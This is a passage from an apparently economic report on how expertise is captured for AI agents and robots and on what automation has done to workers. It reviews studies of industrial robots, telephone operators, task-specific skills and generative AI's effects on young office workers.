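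In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would give up their expertise in this form. They asked 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources to handle a realistic problem, such as an employee who complained about a manager but didn't want the complaint on file. The participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned their answers into a draft skill, and most participants changed little in it.

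Half the participants decided whether to let AI systems reuse this material, and the other half decided whether to let human professionals reuse it. In the AI group, 23 of 30 people agreed (77%), compared with 30 of 31 (97%) in the other group. Five people in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

The participants could pass on facts, procedures and some of the conditions for using them, but were less confident about passing on context. One thought the resulting skill would work for simple conversations, "but not anything that requires interpreting nuance". The difficulty comes partly from writing anything down, because participants worried about lost context just as often when the material was for other people. About a third of those who agreed to share with AI held back their conversations with colleagues and an eighth held back their written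 reasoning, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

Song and colleagues didn't measure how well an AI agent then did the work, so their study shows what people were willing to hand over, but not how much of their expertise that included. An hour-long simulation is also unlikely to bring out everything a manager has learned in ten years.

### Teaching a robot by demonstration

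Text already records much of what office workers do, but almost nobody has recorded how a hand opens a plastic sleeve. Robot developers have to collect such examples themselves, a method known as learning from demonstration. It usually goes like this:

1. **Recording.** A person wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and moves two hand-held controllers, which the robot's arms follow. Sensors record the images, the movement of each joint and the pressure of the grip.
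2. **Training.** Developers fit a model to the recordings, so that it takes in camera images and puts out the next movement.
3. **Testing.** The robot does the task alone, with the objects in slightly different places.
4. **Correction.** When it goes wrong, a person takes over and puts it right, and the developers add the correction to the training data. A small mistake can leave a sleeve half open in a way that no recording shows, and the next movement is then likely to be worse.
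5. **Use.** The robot starts work at one station on the line, with somebody nearby to deal with failures.

Recording takes a lot of work. Even simple motions often need hundreds or thousands of repetitions, and sequences of actions are much harder than single ones, according to the Gansu government's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*. The Fujian government (2026) describes a centre where operators will guide robots through thousands of repetitions of tasks such as stacking cups and wiping tables.

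Reuters visited a similar centre in Liuzhou, China, for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). A novice trainer there might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50. Demonstrating a task to a robot is evidently a skill that takes practice, and perhaps one that trainers, like craft workers, can't fully explain.

Developers can save money by collecting training data without a robot. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* describes people who earn about 20 yuan (just under $3) an hour wearing sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes. Ordinary video from a head-mounted camera is even cheaper. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai collected more than a million hours of such video in a month.

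But video leaves out much of what the hand is doing, including how hard it squeezes. A robot that has learned to pick up steel plates, which are common in India, may crush a ceramic one. Developers also have to work out how to adapt a person's movements to a robot's body. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia told Shao that video of people is most useful when combined with robot demonstrations and simulation.

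### Filming factory workers

Some of the workers filmed to train robots do narrowly divided jobs. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons into plastic wrapping at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She has worked there six days a week for ten years and earns $90 a month. When NPR met her, she was wearing a head camera for the third time. She said nobody had told her that the recordings were for training robots.

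A robot is unlikely to take Kirubakaran's own job soon. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, a company in Karur that collects this kind of data, expects robots in India to cost more than people. Current wages and machine prices support his view. Kirubakaran earns less than 40 cents an hour, so paying her to pack a shirt in ten seconds would cost about a tenth of a cent. At that wage, the $60,000 packing machine described earlier would have to pack about 56 million shirts a year to pay for itself. A humanoid robot for the home sells for $20,000, which is more than 18 years of her pay, before electricity and repairs.

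Robots trained on such recordings could work in other countries, though. Objectways also prepares data on repetitive industrial jobs for foreign clients. The packer in Karur may keep her job because her pay is low, while a developer uses recordings of her movements to build a robot that replaces a better-paid packer elsewhere. Shankar's Indian clients mostly want robots for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote places.

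DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear such cameras and that many fear surveillance and job losses. In China, the online retailer JD.com plans eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers in collecting data, according to Zhou's *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (2026) for Rest of World. Two data companies in Guangdong province were already working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories.

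Unlike the professionals whom Song and colleagues studied, Kirubakaran apparently couldn't refuse to share what she knew, because nobody told her she was sharing anything. The camera also records any time-saving trick she might have kept from her manager.

### What factory robots could do in late 2026

Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast, but few go to factories. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports the research firm Counterpoint's latest estimate that more than 38,000 robots were shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Growth came mostly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

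These figures are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100 robots, Counterpoint's estimate of 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone.

Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's figure of 22,000 humanoid robots by use. Manufacturing took 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots, and warehouses and logistics took 4.9%. About a third went into entertainment. Another 27% went to research and the production of training data, about twice manufacturing's share. Robot makers are preparing for more demand. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that a new plant can build 10,000 industrial humanoids a year.

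The best results come from single tasks under fixed conditions. The table uses the robot makers' own figures, as reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

| Task | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Separating pieces of cloth for sewing | 97% success | One product and one type of fabric |
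| Work at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | One trial |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker | One station on the line |
| Folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms | 56% success | 30 homes that were new to the robots |

The cloth result is impressive, given that Tesla failed in 2018 to build a robot that could pick up limp mats. Aitu, the company that developed the cloth-handling robot, expects it to pay for itself in about 18 months. But with a 97% success rate, a robot that tried to separate one piece every 12 seconds would fail about nine times an hour, so somebody has to stay nearby. The electronics trial looks better, but a robot that made one error in every 760 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 2,283 tasks without a mistake.

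Robots perform less well when the work changes. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said its robots in car factories do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task (Gasgoo). Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that getting robots to handle unfamiliar materials is still a central technical problem. He expects the industry will still be proving from 2026 to 2028 that robots can do individual steps.

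Moravec's paradox now needs some revision. In August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Machines have mastered at least one kind of movement that took a very long time to evolve. They are still much worse with their hands, which both packers and toolmakers depend on.

### Why narrow tasks still come first

A machine that learns from examples does not need anyone to state a rule, but it does need enough examples (say, 1,000 good recordings of a task for a robot). Narrow jobs produce far more examples of each task than craft work does.

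| Task in one factory | How often it comes up | Time to record 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a shirt | 360 times an hour | Under 3 hours |
| Grinding one kind of face on a die | 500 times a year | 2 years |
| Repairing one particular fault | Twice a year | 500 years |

The difference is larger than the table shows. Packing one shirt is much like packing the next, so 1,000 recordings cover nearly everything that will happen. Repairs differ from each other, so 1,000 recordings might not be enough, even if someone could collect them.

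Narrow jobs contain rare events too, but even these happen fairly often. The packers in the earlier example pulled out one stained shirt in every 200. A hundred recordings would probably include no stained shirts, and a robot trained on them would pack the stained shirts with the rest. But a week of filming one packer would capture almost a hundred stained shirts, which might be enough to learn from.

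*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model in which people produce data as a by-product of doing a task, and the data make machines better at that task. As in other task models, a machine takes over once it is cheaper than a worker, so tasks with plenty of data are automated first. The machines then keep producing data about the task, which makes them better still.

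How far automation spreads depends partly on whether tasks can replace each other. If the economy needs some of every task, people keep doing the ones with little data, and their work slowly produces enough data for machines to take over those too. If customers can make do with more of what machines already produce well, investment may stay in those tasks and people may keep the others permanently.

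Even when machines eventually take over almost all tasks, they take over the last ones slowly. The share left to people shrinks as a power of time. In a simple case, a share of 10% after ten years would still be 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Machines could do these last tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

Farboodi and colleagues don't test this theory on real occupations. The theory also implies that rare tasks are harder to automate, even if they take little skill. Clearing an oddly shaped gutter may produce very little data and pay badly. Programming takes years to learn, but programmers have published plenty of code for models to learn from. The link between narrow work and plentiful data is therefore much stronger for manual work than for office work.

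The order could also change if data from one task helped with others. Farboodi and colleagues find that if a chain of such links connects every task to every other, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, including those with few examples of their own. Weak links would delay this for a long time. The household robots offer some evidence that these links exist. They succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, but a version trained without their maker's data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9%. Unitree has to retrain its robots for each new task, which suggests that the links are still weak in factories.

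Firms could also pool their recordings. If a thousand factories each repaired the same fault twice a year, recorded every repair and agreed to share the recordings, they would produce 2,000 examples a year. Something like this happened in customer support, where the tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Individual agents had seldom seen these problems, but the company had enough recorded chats about them to train a model. When the whole company had too few examples of a problem, the tool made no suggestion and the agent had to solve it without help.

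## Who lost work to industrial robots, and where they could go

Industrial robots run without an operator, and firms can reprogram them for different narrow manual tasks, such as welding, painting, assembling or packing. Factories have installed them in large numbers since the early 1990s, so economists have had time to find out what happened to the people who used to do this work.

### American areas with more robots had fewer jobs

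Nobody has counted the robots in every town, so the best-known studies estimate each area's exposure from its industries:

exposure = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + … + sₙ × rₙ

Here s is the share of the area's workers in an industry, and r is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers. German car makers, for example, added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. If a fifth of a town's workers made cars and no other local industry bought robots, the town's exposure would be at least 20 robots per thousand workers.

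*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. An American industry might buy robots because it was already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. The paper therefore based its measure of exposure on how many robots the same industries had bought in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. It also checked that the most exposed areas had not been doing worse than others before 1990.

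One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, probably because people who had lost factory wages spent less locally.

Robots also make goods cheaper for people in other areas. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally and that wages fell by 0.42%. These estimates depend on their model of how areas trade with each other, so they are less certain than the local ones.

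The job losses were mostly in manual occupations, including assemblers, material handlers, welders and machinists. The losses among assemblers and material handlers fit the claim about narrow work, since many of them have narrow jobs. But machinists, who train for years, also lost jobs.

Few of the people who lost work seem to have found other jobs nearby. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no growth in other occupations in the exposed areas. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it, and claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Some people moved away, but estimates of how many are imprecise.

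The car industry accounts for about two-thirds of the differences in exposure to robots between areas, so anything else that hurt car towns could distort the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore separated robots in car factories from robots elsewhere, and found similar effects for both.

Other American research has found job gains. ITIF's *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes a study of the years 2005 to 2016 by the economists Jon Chung and Yong Suk Lee. They found that robots reduced employment and wages at first, but that the effect later reversed as firms and workers adjusted. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who still found losses when they extended their data to 2014. The estimates range from three jobs lost per robot to at least thirteen gained,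 which suggests that they are sensitive to the years and methods researchers choose.

Other studies compare groups of people instead of places. In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues extended this work by comparing 500 groups, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether people were born in the country. Groups that lost tasks to automation fell behind, but when a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These estimates cover software and other machinery as well as robots. They are for groups, not individuals, so they can't show whether a displaced welder got one of the new tasks.

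Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, also found losses in China, using repeated surveys of the same households. When exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, employment was 7% lower and hourly earnings 8% lower. People who kept working put in 8% more hours, which would roughly make up for the lower hourly pay. The effects were concentrated among less educated workers and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers.

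### German factories kept their workers and hired fewer young people

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, yet *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found almost no effect on total employment there. The study covered 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014 and used much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo. Each robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about 2 jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as cleaning, security and IT. Both estimates are imprecise, and by the stricter of the study's two tests, both could be due to chance.

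More than half of the loss of manufacturing jobs came from young people who would otherwise have started work in a factory. People who already worked in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant but less likely to move to another one.

Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, were between 22 and 44, and had held their jobs for at least two years. The table uses the study's estimates to compare people in an industry with many robots (at the 75th percentile of exposure) with people in an industry with few (at the 25th). The figures are differences in days of employment over the following twenty years.

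| | Same type of occupation | Different type of occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original plant | +71 days | +101 days |
| Another employer | −124 days | −18 days |

The more exposed workers spent an extra 171 days at their original plant, and most of those extra days were in a different type of occupation. In the study's comparison of local areas, the workers who stayed also tended to move into better-paid, less routine occupations with more graduates.

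Total earnings hardly changed. Over the twenty years, the more exposed workers gained about 43% of one year's pay at their original plant but lost slightly more than that elsewhere. An extra 171 days of work at the old wage would account for the whole gain at the original plant, so the gain isn't good evidence that robots raised the pay of the people who stayed.

Machine operators, whose tasks the robots were most likely to take over, lost the most pay, even though German employers kept many of the workers. They lost about 41% of one year's pay over the whole period, or roughly 2% a year. People in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained a little.

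### Why Germany did better

Dismissing workers was costly for German employers, and works councils, through which employees have a say in how a firm is run, could bargain over ways to avoid layoffs. Dauth and colleagues compared regions with strong and weak trade unions, using union membership as a rough measure of workers' protection. Robots increased the number of people who stayed at their original plant by twice as much in the strongly unionised regions, and the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs there was only about a third as large. The estimates are too imprecise to rely on the exact ratios, and strongly unionised regions may differ from the others in other ways.

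Job protection can't be the whole explanation, because the plants also had to find the workers something useful to do. Robots led more workers to stay at their plants, and about three-quarters of that increase was in occupations other than the one they had started in. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier presentation by the same team, lists retraining within firms as one reason. About 75% of the workers in the later study had completed vocational training, typically an apprenticeship, and it seems plausible that broad training made them easier to reassign. But nobody has tested this by comparing German workers with and without such training. The later study found no sign that existing workers went back to university.

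Demand probably helped too. The gain in service jobs came mainly from areas exposed to robots in car making, one of Germany's largest export industries. A car maker that sells worldwide can expand a great deal when its costs fall, and then needs more cleaners, programmers and guards. In the United States, by contrast, local services shrank along with the factories.

These explanations are hard to separate because the two countries differed in all of these ways at once. In Germany, young people in exposed regions also became less likely to complete an apprenticeship and more likely to get a university degree. That may have been good for them, but it meant fewer people entered the main route into German craft work.

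### Inside the firms that bought robots

Studies of local areas can't distinguish between firms that buy robots and their competitors. Denmark imports almost all its industrial robots, so Humlum (*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, 2021) could use customs records to find the buyers. Humlum compared 454 of these firms with similar firms in the same industries that had not bought robots. After buying robots, firms produced about 20% more but spent 20% less on wages for production workers such as assemblers and welders. Their total wage bill rose by 8% because they hired more technicians, engineers and researchers.

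Humlum then used an economic model to estimate the effect on Denmark as a whole. Robots raised average real wages by 0.8%, while production workers in manufacturing lost 5.4% and technical workers gained 3.3%. The loss would have been eight times larger if workers had been unable to switch occupations. Older production workers did worst, because younger ones had fewer specialised skills to lose and more years to benefit from changing occupations.

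Dutch data suggest that figures like these can overstate the effect on a particular person's pay. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked firms' robot imports to tax records for 2009 to 2020. At firms with robots, wages fell by 5.4% among workers whose tasks robots could do, such as manual workers in routine jobs, and rose by 3.4% among other workers. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the changes shrank to a fall of 1% and a rise of 1.5%. Firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do.

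The 1% pay cut understates the loss to workers whose tasks robots could do, because it applies only to those who still had a job. These workers were also less likely to stay in employment, and they worked fewer hours. Only 218 firms in the data bought robots, and the analysis of how wages changed around the purchase follows workers for just one year afterwards, which is too short to show how their careers turned out.

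Workers can also lose their jobs because a competitor bought robots. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) studied American manufacturing plants between 2010 and 2022. Plants that adopted robots ended up with about 15% more employees than similar plants that didn't, and asked for more skill in design and maintenance. Plants without robots lost employees. The Dutch study found the same pattern. Comparing the two kinds of firm therefore overstates the jobs gained from robots, because part of the difference comes from jobs lost at firms without them.

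### Why a narrow skill is hard to sell

Economists used to divide the skills people learn at work into general skills, useful to any employer, and firm-specific skills, useful only to the present one. Skill tied to a particular task, which Gibbons and Waldman called task-specific human capital, falls between the two. A packer who is fast at sleeving shirts can use that speed in another factory, but it is no use in a job without packing.

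For their comparison of occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg calculated the distance between each pair. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that workers do in one occupation and b₁, b₂ and so on are the amounts in another, the distance is

1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)]

The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have none in common.

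Suppose a textile factory lays off two people. A packer spent the whole day packing shirts. A dispatch worker spent 40% of the time packing, 30% checking the shirts and 30% keeping records. Three jobs are on offer nearby:

| Job on offer | Packing | Checking | Records | Distance for the packer | Distance for the dispatch worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer at another factory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.31 |
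| Stock clerk | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Inspector | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The packer is a perfect match for the first job, but if packing machines have become cheap enough for one factory, the other factory will probably buy one soon. The packer then has to compete for jobs in which most of the work is new to them, while the dispatch worker has already done some of everything the other two jobs involve.

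The German figures fit this example. In the table of working days, the largest loss was in the same type of occupation at another employer. A machine operator whose plant bought robots could in principle have used the same skill at a nearby plant, but those plants were buying robots too. Workers can take task-specific skill from one firm to another, but that helps little when a machine can do the same task at all of them.

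An important weakness of the measure is that it compares the mix of tasks in two jobs but ignores how long those tasks take to learn. The packer is a long way from the inspector's job on this scale but might learn it in a month. House painters and painting restorers might look close if the survey recorded both jobs as painting. Distance therefore shows how much of a person's experience is relevant to a new job, but not how hard it would be to learn the rest of the job.

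Losing a narrow job may also close off a route to a better one. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* argues that studies of immediate job and wage losses may understate the harm from robots, because robots can change a worker's whole career. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation Doesn't Just Cut Jobs, It Slows Career Progression* reports that Americans became less likely to move into higher-earning jobs between 2000 and 2017, although this trend could have many causes. It also reports that more people went to college in areas where workers had better long-term prospects. But in Germany, young people got more education where robots had reduced the prospects of factory work, so poorer prospects in one kind of job don't always discourage study.

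### Telephone operators

Few jobs have been as close to a single task as the early telephone operator's, which was to connect calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. In the early twentieth century, this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national telephone network, so callers could dial numbers themselves.

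AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city, which let the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compare women in cities that had switched with women in cities that were still waiting (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024). Mechanical switching eliminated most of the telephone operators' jobs in a city. However, young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before, because other employers were hiring more typists, secretaries and restaurant workers.

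The women who were operators when the machines arrived did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through the census and found that, ten years later, they were more likely than other operators to be in a lower-paying occupation or no longer working.

In the American telephone system, existing workers bore most of the loss and the next generation found other work, while German manufacturing plants kept many existing workers and hired fewer young people. One likely reason is that a car plant had other jobs for a welder, but a telephone exchange that no longer needed people to connect calls had much less for its operators to do. Protection against dismissal would have helped the operators only if AT&T had been willing to retrain them or pay them to do nothing.

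The operators are the best historical support for the idea that people in narrow jobs have trouble selling their skills, but the evidence doesn't show that narrowness caused the trouble. An operator of 30 applying for a typing job competed with girls who had just learned to type at school, and someone of that age who had lost a broader job might have found this just as hard. To separate the effect of narrow work from that of age, a study would need to compare operators with women who lost more varied jobs in the same cities.

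### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Two people with the same job title may have different strengths, so automation can help one and harm the other. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) uses a model to estimate who would gain and who would lose if language models took over information-processing tasks.

In the model, a worker's wage depends on their skill at each task, weighted by how much time the task takes in their occupation. When a machine takes over a task, that task's weight falls to zero and the other weights grow in proportion. Wages are expressed in logarithms, so a rise of 0.2 means a wage increase of about 22% and a fall of 0.4 means a cut of about 33%.

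Suppose two clerks earn the same. Anna is very good at processing information, while Ben is better at dealing with customers and coordinating other people's work.

| Task | Weight before | Weight after | Anna's skill | Ben's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing information | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Customer service | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before automation, skill contributes 0.6 to each clerk's log wage. Afterwards it contributes 0.2 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben. If nothing else changes, Anna's wage falls by a third and Ben's rises by more than a fifth. Anna and Ben would have the same score on an exposure index, since they have the same job.

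To apply this to real occupations, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They couldn't observe skills directly, so they inferred them from the jobs and wages of Americans whom a survey had followed since 1979. Someone who earns a lot as a software engineer, for example, is probably good at coding. If the same person later becomes an economist, a job that combines coding with writing, their new wage suggests how well they write.

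In the 2025 version, the people who lost the most had chosen office jobs because they were especially good at processing information. They tended to leave for their next-best occupation and take a pay cut. Colleagues who were better with customers stayed and earned more. The people who gained the most moved into these occupations after automation. They had stayed out before because they were poor at the part of the work that machines now did.

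The model has changed since then. In slides for a June 2026 conference, under the same title, Freund and Mann (2026) report that the biggest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. They call the losers who stay "trapped". The other occupations these people could most easily enter use the same skill, so their pay there falls at the same time. The packer in the earlier example has this problem when a machine is about to take the only job that suits the packer perfectly.

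The newer version also projects that moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them. Workers gain if machines take over some of the tasks they are worse at and lose if machines take over the tasks they do best.

These are projections of what would happen if AI automated particular tasks. The model also assumes that people's skills never change, so Anna can't get better at dealing with customers however long she does it. This assumption probably exaggerates the lasting losses, especially for young workers. Only 2% of the occupations in the 2025 version spend more than half their time on a single kind of task, so we can learn very little from the model about people like the telephone operators.

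### When a craft worker has more to lose

A craft can be as specific as a narrow skill, and it usually pays better, so a craft worker who has to change occupations can lose more pay. At median American wages, a toolmaker who loses a job and becomes a machinist earns about 8% less. If no machine shop nearby is hiring and the toolmaker becomes a packer, the loss is 43%. A packer who loses a job and finds another low-paid one may lose almost nothing in hourly pay, though weeks without work can do serious harm to someone on that wage.

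The robot studies give some support to this. Machinists and welders were among the Americans who lost work. In Germany, people who had completed vocational training seem to have lost about the same share of their earlier earnings as people without it, although both estimates are imprecise. The same percentage is a larger sum on a craft worker's wage. Humlum's finding that older production workers lost most is also consistent with this, as is the earlier evidence on highly paid workers whose skills were tied to an old method.

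None of these studies directly compares a displaced craft worker with a displaced labourer who had the same job prospects. Even so, people in narrow jobs probably have fewer other jobs where their experience counts, though they also have less experience to lose. The dispatch worker in the example, whose tasks were varied but quick to learn, may be safer than either the packer or the toolmaker.

A toolmaker's best protection is a related trade, such as machining, that still uses much of the same skill and pays about as much. When machines took over a glass-blower's product, the glass-blower could sometimes switch to making other shapes, but many British hand-loom weavers had nowhere better to go. A 30-year-old toolmaker who can't find such a trade has time to learn another, but a 58-year-old might never earn back the cost of retraining, and few employers would want to pay for it.

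## Experience, seniority and generative AI in office work

When German factories bought robots, they mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people. American employers may have done something similar in offices since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, a worker's experience may matter more in office work than how narrow the job is.

### Fewer openings for young workers

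The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

| Age | Occupations | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
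|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | Two most exposed groups | −11% |
| 22 to 25 | Three least exposed groups | +10% |
| 35 to 49 | Two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages | Most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages | All occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%, and the shortfall is up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew.

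The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed in response to exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people whom firms never hired, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The 1.5 million estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued.

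A 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation get the same score on an exposure index, so something else must explain the difference in their employment. The older worker's tacit knowledge could explain it. But a firm that needs fewer people can also avoid the trouble of layoffs by not replacing those who leave, which would protect existing workers even if they knew no more than beginners.

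To look for signs of tacit knowledge, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. For workers over 50, the difference was less than one point. Employment of people in their forties grew by about 2 points more where working with AI was more common.

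They also scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score came mainly from the formal education a job requires, and the tacit score from the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge largely disappears after controlling for the share of workers with degrees, which isn't surprising because the score is based mainly on formal education. The result for tacit knowledge remains, but it is a correlation across occupations that differ in many other ways.

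### Interest rates, over-hiring and earlier recessions

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates can also discourage hiring. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew by 17.9 points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

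Government records suggest a larger role for interest rates. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), found a 12.4% decline among workers aged 22 to 24. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

Another possible explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected the mistake. Excluding technology firms, the likeliest to have done this, makes the gap only slightly smaller, and excluding computer occupations makes almost no difference. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations did gain about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but that lead had gone by November 2022. The most exposed group has since fallen about 17 points below its pre-pandemic position, which is probably further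 than a correction would have taken it.

Still, Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the prospects of workers in exposed jobs were already getting worse before generative AI could have affected them. Whatever caused that decline may have continued after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the payroll study's gap from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, controlling for education also removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

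The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a large Census survey, and the survey result could easily be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, raise what may be the most serious objection. They compared young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. By this measure, employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. It had also fallen by about 15% and 18% in the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this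 time their employment held up.

In Denmark, young workers' employment has declined no more at workplaces that encourage AI use than at others, which also counts against AI as the cause. There is good evidence that young people have fewer openings in exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The problem is serious for the people affected, whatever the cause. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that computer science graduates face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

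### What schooling and experience now pay

If AI makes codified knowledge easy to get but leaves tacit knowledge scarce, schooling should raise pay less than before and experience should raise it more. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tested this with about 656,000 pay records for American workers from January 2018 to June 2026. It compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters.

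Their method measures differences in pay between people in the same occupation. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay in exposed occupations by 7.5 log points (a log point is roughly 1%). Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the return in the least exposed occupations. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague would have earned about 35% more before ChatGPT and about 32% more afterwards.

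The effect on experience depends on how much of it a worker already has:

| Years since leaving school | Change in the return to one more year |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 log points |
| 15 | No clear change |
| 25 | −0.12 log points |

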